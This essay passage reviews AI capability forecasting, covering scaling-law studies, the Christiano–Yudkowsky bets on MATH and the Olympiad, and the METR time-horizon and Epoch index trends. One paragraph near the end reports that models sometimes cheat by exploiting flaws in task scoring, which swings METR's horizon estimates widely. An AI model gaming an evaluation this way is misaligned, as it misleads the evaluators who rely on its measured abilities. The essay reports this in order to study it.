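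On the main example, a benchmark of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. The proportion fell to about 40% when the score compared the right answer only with the other answers on offer. Marking each question simply right or wrong lowered it further. Using the Brier score instead of right-or-wrong marks recovered some of the lost correlation, but not the part lost by comparing the right answer only with the others on offer. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

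Forecasting whether a model will get a multiple-choice question right requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose that a small model gives the right answer a probability of 4% and the three wrong ones 3%, 1% and 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives the right answer 8%, but what it has learned also raises one wrong answer to 9%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, as a smooth law might predict, but the model now gets the question wrong.

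This result counts against the more optimistic reading of the 2023 paper, which is that a continuous metric restores predictability. Brier scores are continuous, but they didn't make performance on these benchmarks much more predictable.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) measured how often task scores have a regular relation to loss. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether each score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Scores did so on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse as loss improved, rose and fell, fluctuated noisily, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

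They also found that loss has a Y-axis problem, because someone has to choose the text on which to measure it. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models lay on the same curve. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better for a given loss. On a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better. Details of the test also mattered. One set of common-sense questions gave an irregular curve in one research group's experiments and a clean one in another's, which used a different number of answer choices.

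Cotra had wanted Yudkowsky to bet against a method that extrapolated scores from the size of models. These findings suggest that the method would often have been wrong. But Yudkowsky needed scores to rise above its predictions, and breakthroughs were only one of the five kinds of irregularity, so it is far from clear that he would have won. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice, and their data come from two projects that may share biases. Average scores may also be more predictable than scores on individual benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the study that supplied the 46 tasks as finding clearer trends in dozens of benchmarks combined than in single ones.

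### Training the same model again

Most graphs of emergence show one model at each size, because large models are too expensive to train twice. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained very small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its data. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, runs either learned a method that worked on the longer numbers or failed, with few in between.

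As the models grew, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. A single run at each size could therefore give either a smooth curve or a sudden one, depending on luck. Suppose, hypothetically, that models of four increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of learning a skill. A developer who trains one of each has a 10% chance of first seeing the skill at the smallest size, 27% at the second, 38% at the third and 23% at the largest. The published graph would show an abrupt threshold in each case, so three developers could honestly report three different thresholds.

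Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which varies continuously, so strict marking did not create the clusters. They also found one real threshold, at three layers. Models with fewer layers never learned to add the longer numbers, and at three layers successful runs suddenly appeared. But most runs did not succeed until well past that size, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have put the threshold in the wrong place.

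To check this on a working language model, they took Qwen2.5, an open family of models, scrambled part of its upper layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture that was one-tenth MMLU questions. Runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version again split into two groups, and the split was statistically significant when measured by loss (p < 0.001). The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored about as well as guessing or better. This ability is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the failures scored near 0% for not answering in the required multiple-choice form, and learning the form alone brings a model up to 25%.

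These results weaken both sides of the original dispute. Individual models did jump, even on a continuous measure, so the scoring can't explain everything. But the *chance* of success often changed gradually, and Christiano could reasonably treat that as the trend. Measuring it would take many runs, though, and a company that trains one enormous model has only one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar randomness within training, based on ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned to attend to the parts of the text that the task depended on. All these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has published eighty runs of a leading model.

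### Forecasting the useful score

Loss might still be a good guide if models with the same loss always had the same abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that such models do when trained on the same data, even if they differ in size or design. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models with nearly identical loss can have substantially different abilities. Differences in training data may explain some of this conflict, but they don't explain the results for Zhao's retrained models, whose distribution of training loss had one smooth peak while their distribution of MMLU scores had two peaks.

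Even if models with the same loss always had the same abilities, forecasters wouldn't know what abilities come with a loss of 2.0 until somebody built the first model to reach it. Lourie and colleagues concede that the abilities may be hard to know in advance. The match between loss and ability is useful to a developer who wants to copy a competitor cheaply, but much less useful for the question that divided Yudkowsky and Christiano, which was about systems that nobody had built.

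Some recent attempts to forecast task scores have gone better. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), researchers trained a neural network on records from publicly available models and used it to predict a model's later scores. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of models it hadn't seen. But an average can hide a large miss on the one task that jumps, and the network has earlier scores to work from. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Krajewski and colleagues found that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers control the training conditions. The paper's review of earlier work also mentions that scores can look more predictable after developers train their models on the test task. That fits Yudkowsky's expectation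 that benchmark trends would continue partly because people work on the benchmarks.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a method aimed more directly at scores that have not yet started to rise. The researchers give models hints of varying strength, which can raise a small model's score above the floor, and find that accuracy changes predictably with hint strength and model size. They fit one formula to the smallest models in a family at every hint level, use it to forecast how the largest models will score without hints, and compare the forecast with the real scores.

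The large models already existed, so the researchers could have adjusted their method until it worked. This is still a much better test than re-scoring old answers, because the large models' results played no part in the fit. It would be real evidence for Christiano if somebody used hints to forecast when a model not yet trained would first pass a test that every existing model fails, and the forecast proved right. If the model passed years earlier than forecast, even though the hinted scores had risen smoothly, Yudkowsky could fairly say that those scores had measured something else.

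## Forecasts made in advance and how they turned out

Professional forecasters had already predicted scores on MATH when Cotra suggested in September 2021 that Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on it. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created MATH, commissioned the forecasts that summer through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Sixty to seventy people competed for $5,000 in prizes on each of four benchmarks. They forecast the best score any AI system would reach by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025, and stated how uncertain they were. Steinhardt published the results each summer, including in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

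### MATH and MMLU

The best score on MATH in August 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by June 2023, 31% by June 2024 and 52% by June 2025. The 52% forecast astonished Steinhardt, who thought most people would get fewer than half the questions right. But on June 30, 2022, the date set for the first forecasts, a Google language model called Minerva appeared with a score of 50.3%.

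| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising photographs altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. If those intervals had been accurate and the benchmarks independent, two or more of the four results would have been that high only about 1.4% of the time. The two weren't independent, though, since both test language models, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit, and the actual MATH result of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

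This was close to the basket of benchmarks Cotra had proposed, and Yudkowsky would have done well betting against these forecasters. It is less clear that he would have beaten Christiano, who never gave a number for MATH.

Minerva raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50% in one step, nearly three years earlier than the forecasters' path implied. However, there was hardly any earlier trend to break, because MATH was only a few months old in August 2021 and researchers had apparently tried little more than GPT-2 with some extra training and GPT-3 with a few examples. Minerva trained on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning, and took a majority vote among its answers. Christiano could reasonably call it the first serious attempt. He had always said that big jumps happen where few people have tried, but he hadn't said beforehand that MATH was such a case.

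One of Steinhardt's readers thought the forecasters should have looked at what usually happens to new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew this might still have guessed 12.7%, but with a much wider range.

The forecasts were more accurate in the second year. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to solve problems step by step raised the MATH record to 69.6% by June 2023. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts in July 2022, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters were about right on MATH this time but again far too low on MMLU.

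Steinhardt had also written down where he expected the improvement on MATH to come from. Most of the sources he listed contributed, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more text. Because he published this reasoning, readers could check whether he was right for the right reasons, which a percentile alone doesn't show.

The MATH forecasts also needed rules about what counted as a score. A few weeks after the 2023 deadline, a paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool that let it run programs, but the Metaculus question had excluded calculators since early 2022. The OpenAI paper behind the 69.6% also included a better way of choosing among answers that added about ten points, but this higher score didn't count because the method relied on training data the rules forbade. Without such rules, a writer could have picked one of these figures afterwards and reported anything from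 good forecasting to another large surprise.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students have nine hours, over two days, to solve six problems worth a total of 42 points. In November 2021, Yudkowsky learned that Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. He doubled that figure and estimated the chance at 16% or more. Christiano's first estimate was below 4%, but he raised it to 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds.

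Christiano published the terms of the bet in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They required an AI built before the contest to reach a gold-medal score, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. In a separate clause, Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. Yudkowsky gave no figure for this clause. The hardest problem would be Problem 6 unless Problem 6 was geometry, or Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases it would be Problem 3. Christiano would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. Readers soon pointed out that a suitable program can solve some problems in one line even though students find them very hard.

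They also agreed on how much evidence the result would provide. Yudkowsky's probability of an AI gold was twice Christiano's, so a gold would double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one bit of evidence. If no AI won gold, the odds would shift towards Christiano by a ratio of 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano thought silver or bronze was much more likely than gold, perhaps 20%, and said those medals wouldn't count for either of them.

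In July 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver level at the IMO with 28 points, using specialised systems that took longer than the contest allows. By the following summer, according to a commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), the prediction market Manifold's estimate of the chance of gold had fallen from around 85% to about 40%. Then both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, for solving the first five problems. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports that the IMO's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had its proofs marked by three former medallists. Neither company's model solved Problem 6, so the 2025 results did not count against Christiano's estimate of a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

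The terms were careful, but traders on Manifold's page for the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, still disputed whether a new model could meet them by solving the 2024 exam in 2025. Christiano said that only the 2025 contest still counted, because the AI had to exist before the problems did. According to a comment under his original post, the market resolved to yes after the golds, and Christiano confirmed it.

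Yudkowsky therefore won his bit, but the win is very weak evidence about whether progress was smooth. Suppose one AI solves an extra problem every year and reaches five in 2025, while another solves none until the spring of 2025 and then solves five. Yudkowsky would have won in either case. Google's actual score rose from 28 points to 35 in a year, the equivalent of one more problem, although it had also switched to a general language model.

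A pass mark also makes the outcome depend on luck. Both companies would have had silver with one point fewer. Commenters noted that the 2025 exam was unusually easy, with five problems rated 25 or lower in difficulty for the first time in twenty years. The same two models might have missed gold on a harder exam, and Christiano would then have won even though AI was no worse at mathematics.

Christiano had said most of this in advance. The bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was practically no trend to extrapolate, and so few people had worked on proving theorems with AI that a leap there wouldn't contradict his view of crowded fields. Oddly, he also said an AI gold might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. That would more than double the odds, a slightly larger update than the one bit he was awarding Yudkowsky. He added that he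 would update less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

Yudkowsky's number wasn't distinctive either. One commenter in 2022 thought most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16%, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet. A winning forecast is weak support for the forecaster's theory if many people with quite different theories would have made the same forecast.

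Forecasters who correctly predicted the gold medal could still be wrong about how AI would win it. Greg Burnham had given AlphaProof, one of DeepMind's specialised systems, a 70% chance of gold, and said that such a win on an exam that suited it wouldn't change his views much. OpenAI and DeepMind instead used general language models that wrote proofs in ordinary English. The bet's terms didn't cover the method, though OpenAI's researchers considered it the most important part of their result.

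Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's IMO gold, presented it as part of a trend. He listed four mathematics tests by how long their problems take the best humans, which was about 0.1 minutes for the easiest test, 1 minute for MATH, 10 for a harder American contest and 100 for the IMO. Each step is tenfold, so the progress looks regular. But in 2021, when Wei was Steinhardt's student, he forecast that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. The time a problem takes a human is a sensible unit, and Wei didn't claim to have foreseen the trend. Still, his list is the kind of orderly history Yudkowsky had complained about, and his 2021 forecast shows how unclear the trend had been in advance.

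The mathematician Terence Tao objected to comparing the companies' scores with one another or with students' scores. He pointed out that a student who might not get bronze under exam conditions could reliably reach gold if given several days to work, or a team leader who submits only the best of six attempts. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported score unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest. Christiano and Yudkowsky had specified the exam and the pass mark, but not how many attempts an AI could make in parallel or how much computing power it could use.

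### Shrinking intervals

In the September 2021 transcript from Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky made one general prediction about the near future, which was that AI would take less and less time to go from first managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans at it. Christiano expected this to take years, rather than the decades he recalled it taking for chess and Go.

Whether Go took decades depends on the starting level. Grace estimated that programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner level to above the best humans. But Christiano put the best programs of 2012 at 4 or 5 amateur dan, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. If 5 dan counts as a strong amateur, going from that level to beating Lee took only about four years. Yudkowsky called that a hell of a leap, though he also doubted that the 2012 programs were that good.

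Elo gives a fairer comparison with chess. Chess programs gained 50 points a year, so they needed ten years to gain 500. Before DeepMind started working on Go, Go programs gained 200 points a year and needed only two and a half years to gain the same amount. Yudkowsky was therefore probably right that Go went faster, even though Go programs took decades to cover the whole range of skill.

In mathematics, Christiano had proposed measuring how long AI would take to go from the level of a median high-school student to that of an IMO medallist, but nobody measured precisely when it reached the first level. If Steinhardt was right that most people would score below 50% on MATH, Minerva had passed the median student by June 2022. AI then reached silver-medal level about two years later and gold after three. That timing fits both men's predictions, so it doesn't favour either. AI hadn't overtaken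 the best students by July 2025, when the Chinese team alone had three perfect scores.

A longer list of tasks could easily mislead if it included only those AI has finished. Suppose AI always takes between 2 and 30 years to cross the human range on a task, with every length equally likely. By 2026, it will have finished every task it started in 1980, after an average of 16 years. Of the tasks it started in 2020, it will have finished only those that took six years or less, with an average of 4. Someone who compares only finished tasks will wrongly conclude that the interval has fallen to a quarter of its former length. A proper test of Yudkowsky's prediction would list tasks when AI first manages them and keep counting the ones where it gets stuck.

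Christiano named translation, image recognition and self-driving cars as candidates for the slow end of such a list. He saw a "long slog" in each, with no big jumps. In a later conversation with Christiano and others, Carl Shulman argued that AI had been crossing the human range in many areas over *decades*, and he took this as significant evidence that general AI would arrive more smoothly than modern humans and their culture had. If the time AI takes to cross that range really is shrinking to two or three years, his argument is somewhat weaker. But progress could still be smooth, since AI could pass every level of human ability in turn within a single year.

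### Later panels and surveys

In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a large tournament in which superforecasters and AI specialists made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters initially gave about a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% on the MATH benchmark in 2024. AI had passed 69% by the middle of 2023. The superforecasters made those first forecasts around the time Minerva appeared and hadn't anticipated it, whereas some of the specialists may simply have heard about it before making theirs.

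Both groups submitted final forecasts around October. The specialists' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and they gave a 5% chance of a score above 95%. Before the results came in, Steinhardt compared the groups' forecasts with Metaculus forecasts from August 2023. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the level that the superforecasters had given a 5% chance of exceeding, and a 15% chance that it would exceed the specialists' 5% level. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%. The comparison is provisional because it measures one forecast against another, but it suggests that even after Minerva both groups underestimated the chance of fast progress.

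Financial forecasts are also hard to judge when the starting figure is uncertain. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people, open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, on how AI would progress during 2025. One participant expected annualised AI revenue to grow less than fourfold, from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion. The organisers' final figure was about $30.5 billion, which is nearly sevenfold growth. But the participant later heard that revenue at the end of 2024 had been nearer $6.4 billion, which would make the true growth less than fivefold. Much of the apparent surprise may therefore have come from a bad starting figure. A bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on the economic value of language models could have had the same problem.

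The errors of early 2026 also went mostly in one direction. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reviews forecasts its author had made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast of how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year already looked clearly too low. The author had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and some months later decided that this forecast had failed too. That case turned out to be more ambiguous than the author had assumed, which shows that a forecast in words can be hard to settle even when its author is willing to concede.

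### A steep slope or a jump

Many forecasters have therefore underestimated AI, some repeatedly, and Yudkowsky can fairly say that the future was harder to predict than it looks in hindsight. But people can be badly surprised even when progress is perfectly linear. Suppose a score rises by 15 points every year and forecasters expect 5. Each year's forecast will be ten points too low until they change their estimate of the slope. If the score instead jumps 30 points once and then goes back to gaining 5 a year, the same forecasters will miss badly once and be right afterwards.

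MMLU looks more like the first case. Hypermind's forecasters were ten points too low in 2022 and far too low again in 2023. Steinhardt had warned publicly that their new median of 72.5% seemed too cautious, because combining two existing models should give about 74%. The forecasters should have predicted a steeper trend, and could have done so without anticipating a breakthrough.

MATH looks more like the second. The forecasters were nearly 38 points too low in 2022 and about right in 2023. The choice of scale doesn't explain the difference, since the odds of a correct answer rose about fourteenfold in the first year and only a little over twofold in the second. Two years are too few to be sure, and the forecasters could learn from Minerva before their second attempt. Still, MATH gives the best evidence of a jump among the quantities forecast here.

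Whether Minerva's result counts against Christiano depends on what he would have predicted. Cotra's method of forecasting from model size alone would probably have failed in 2022, because much of Minerva's score came from training on mathematical text and better ways of using the model, but Christiano had preferred to bet on his own judgement. A similar leap would count against him more clearly if it came on a benchmark that many well-funded teams were already trying to beat, after he had published a numerical forecast for it.

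Yudkowsky risked less because he made fewer predictions. His view would have been weakened if AI had needed decades to get from ordinary students' mathematics to an Olympiad medal, or if results on benchmark after benchmark had fallen within the forecasters' ranges. If the 2025 exam had been a little harder, he would have lost an eighth of a bit on a logarithmic score.

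## The trend measures of 2025 and 2026

Models usually reach the top of a benchmark such as MATH within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. A longer trend therefore has to combine several tests. Epoch and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, both did this in 2025, and people who expect steady progress now cite their graphs more than any others. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Epoch combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

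Either measure would have given Yudkowsky the Y-axis he asked for in 2021. The researchers filled in the early years of both graphs afterwards by scoring old models, so their trend lines can be tested as forecasts only against models released after the lines were drawn.

### From task times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure. The researchers assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person one to thirty seconds; one example is picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take a minute to about thirty hours and cover programming, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. The other seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research.

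Skilled people did most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, though the researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which the curve passes 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the model has a 50% chance on a one-hour task, 80% on a 12-minute task and 20% on a five-hour one. Task lengths are measured by how long a skilled person takes, and the model may take much less or much more time.

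Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and that model, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months.

METR's researchers made some of their choices before seeing results, such as writing all the short tasks before any AI had attempted them. But they decided to add these tasks after an exploratory round, in which models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months and models from 2024 alone gave about three months. They thought these figures too unreliable to extrapolate, so they added easy tasks that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could attempt and extended the line back to 2019. A line fitted to the newer models, without the short tasks, had a doubling time of 191 days and ran close to the older models' results. That is a fair check on the trend, but when METR published the graph in March 2025, it showed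 only past results.

### A forecast of three hours

Models released after March 2025 provide a real test of the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At one doubling every 212 days, a one-hour horizon should have grown to 3.1 hours in that time, but METR measured about 12 hours. Even the fastest doubling time in the original 95% confidence interval, 171 days, gives only 4.1 hours.

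In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of its method that has 228 tasks and runs on different software. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The revision raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose only from 56 minutes to 60. METR (2026) also reports that correcting a modelling error lowered recent models' horizons by up to a fifth.

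These revisions don't explain the miss, because METR's measurements of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, were about twice the forecast on both versions of the tasks. On the old tasks, the seven-month line implied 2.3 hours and METR measured 4.8. On the new ones, it implied 2.4 hours and METR measured 5.3. The intervals are wide (from under three hours to over twelve for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks), but Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are highly correlated between models, so the slope is more certain than any single value.

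Going from one hour to twelve takes about 3.6 doublings, or 2.1 years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' formula, that gives a trend break of about 1.1 years, far below the group's ten-year threshold.

Kwa and colleagues had also published a faster trend, with a doubling time of 104 days, based only on the 2024 models. The table shows the time horizon each rate implies for February 2026, starting from one hour in February 2025.

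| Doubling time | Models in the fit | When METR published it | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019 to early 2025 | March 2025 | 3.1 hours |
| 104 days | 2024 | March 2025 | 10 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 to late 2025 | January 2026 | 6.3 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025 | January 2026 | 15 hours |

The faster of the two trend lines available in March 2025 was nearly right, while the slower one was too low by a factor of almost four. The paper emphasized the slower trend. It also extrapolated from the faster one, but with much less confidence because that trend rested on six models. Someone who now describes progress as "on trend" should therefore say which trend they mean, and ideally show that they preferred it at the time.

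According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted the faster curve in April 2025, a few days before OpenAI's newest models matched it. The first result only weakly supported the forecast. One of those models, o3, came out less than two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the slower line implied a time horizon of about 66 minutes and the faster one about 79. METR's interval for o3 on the old tasks ran from 48 to 165 minutes, which includes both. By February 2026 the two lines were seven hours apart, and the result clearly favoured the faster one.

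In the January 2026 fits, the growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. With the revised tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. (The first of these keeps the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.) At these rates, the horizon grows 3.6-fold, sevenfold and 17-fold a year, respectively. METR published all three, so readers can compare them, but someone who quotes only one is choosing a forecast by choosing a starting year.

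METR released these figures about a week before Opus 4.6 appeared, so they too could be tested briefly against a new model. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, the 131-day doubling time implied 7.8 hours for Opus 4.6, and the 89-day doubling time implied 9.4. The measured 12 hours was above both, though well within the uncertainty about Opus 4.5.

The trend's starting year matters even more for longer-range forecasts. Kwa and colleagues used their full trend to forecast when AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours), with a central estimate of late 2029. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, AI would reach that horizon in the spring of 2028 if the horizon doubled every 212 days, in June 2027 if it doubled every 131 days, and in January 2027 if it doubled every 89. In 2025 Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study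 offered evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of general AI. That was reasonable given a seven-month doubling time, but much less so after a year in which the horizon doubled about every three or four months.

### Success rates, tasks and cheating

METR's choice of a 50% success rate also affects how surprising Opus 4.6 looks. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons at 80% and found almost the same doubling time, 213 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, so a model on trend would have reached 46 minutes by February 2026. METR measured 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the starting value comes from the old tasks, but it puts Opus 4.6 only about four months ahead of trend at 80%, compared with more than a year at 50%.

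A model can show progress on one of the two measures and none on the other. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, while its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as older models'. A company that can check the AI's work and throw away half of it may care more about the 50% horizon, while one that can't check will want the 80% horizon or a stricter one that METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure.

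The mix of tasks is harder to fix in advance. METR admits that it updated the suite without rigid selection criteria and that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. People had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, so METR estimated the lengths of the rest. Errors in these estimates can change the trend's slope as well as its level. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, they got a doubling time of around 70 days. They suspected that the people who labelled the tasks had underestimated how long the easiest ones take. That would make weaker models' horizons too short, so later progress would look faster than it was.

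The time horizon also depends on whose completion times are used. On a few real problems from METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. An employer comparing AI with experienced staff should therefore expect a shorter horizon, though the doubling time wouldn't change if the horizon were shorter by a constant factor.

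METR also chooses which models to measure. Its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that limited capacity can force METR to skip releases. The revised version covered 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before, partly because METR left out those too weak at release to affect the trend.

Models can sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring, and METR has to decide how to count such runs. In January 2026, it revised or removed some tasks partly because models could cheat on them too easily. In June, it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating, and considered none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, which is more than a year and a half of progress even at one doubling every 131 days. A forecaster who bet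 on the horizon before June without specifying how to count cheating could have won or lost depending only on which figure was used.

METR was also running out of hard tasks. In its progress report for February, it called the enlarged suite nearly saturated, and it regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Globaia, a site that charts global trends, puts the record in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours. METR therefore can't use the current tasks to determine whether the faster trend continued through the rest of the year.

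A more basic criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared extrapolations of METR's curve with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. He found that real research work is much messier and that AI completes much shorter pieces of it than the extrapolations imply. He writes that the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the curve predicts. He blames benchmarks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, because they leave out work without a clear answer. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't released comparable detail.

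Kwa and colleagues had anticipated this. They scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, but models improved about as quickly on the messier half as on the tidier half. This is decent evidence that messiness lowers success rates without slowing improvement. But no task scored above 8 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. The experiment therefore doesn't cover the kind of work Naam describes, and his data are the better guide to it.

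### An index built from benchmarks

The ECI doesn't depend on timing people. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*, roughly as follows:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

where *s* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. It then finds the values that best fit all the published scores together. The method resembles Elo, with benchmarks in place of opponents.

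This lets Epoch compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose *s* is 1 on two benchmarks. On the easier one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 90%, so B is 2.2 units above A. On the harder one, B scores 10% and model C scores 50%, so C is 2.2 units above B and 4.4 above A. The comparison of A with C depends entirely on B and on the assumed shape of the curve.

Only differences between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are meaningful. According to Globaia, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them. Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can change an older model's score by a few points. A bet on the ECI should therefore specify which version of the index will settle it.

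Epoch AI launched the index with nearly 40 benchmarks and hoped it would reveal changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI soon reported an acceleration, with the best score rising by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warned that its pre-2023 estimates are very uncertain.

Epoch AI found the date of the break by searching data that already ran to late 2025. It fitted several kinds of curve, including a single straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit, which is better than judging by eye. Two straight lines with a break between them did best on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and Epoch's own index of mathematics benchmarks. A writer free to choose any curve could have fitted the hyperbola and reported no break.

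The date of the acceleration is less certain. Epoch AI found that progress on METR's measure accelerated by 40% in October 2024, compared with 90% on the ECI. It connects both accelerations with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. But the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared in September 2024, five months after the ECI's break. In a separate analysis by model type, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while other models gained 6. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single break point is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more gradual.

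Later scores are a much better test of the faster line than any fit to old scores. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later. Starting from GPT-5 makes the test slightly easier, because Epoch used some later models to estimate the slope. Gemini 3 Pro, which was one of those models and scored 154 in November 2025, is a stricter starting point.

| Starting point | September 2026 at 15 points a year | At 8 points a year | GPT-6 Astra |
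|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 166 | 159 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 166 | 160 | 167 |

The faster line was accurate to within about a point, or less than a month of progress. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected benchmark trends to continue, so its accuracy is little evidence for one's view over the other's.

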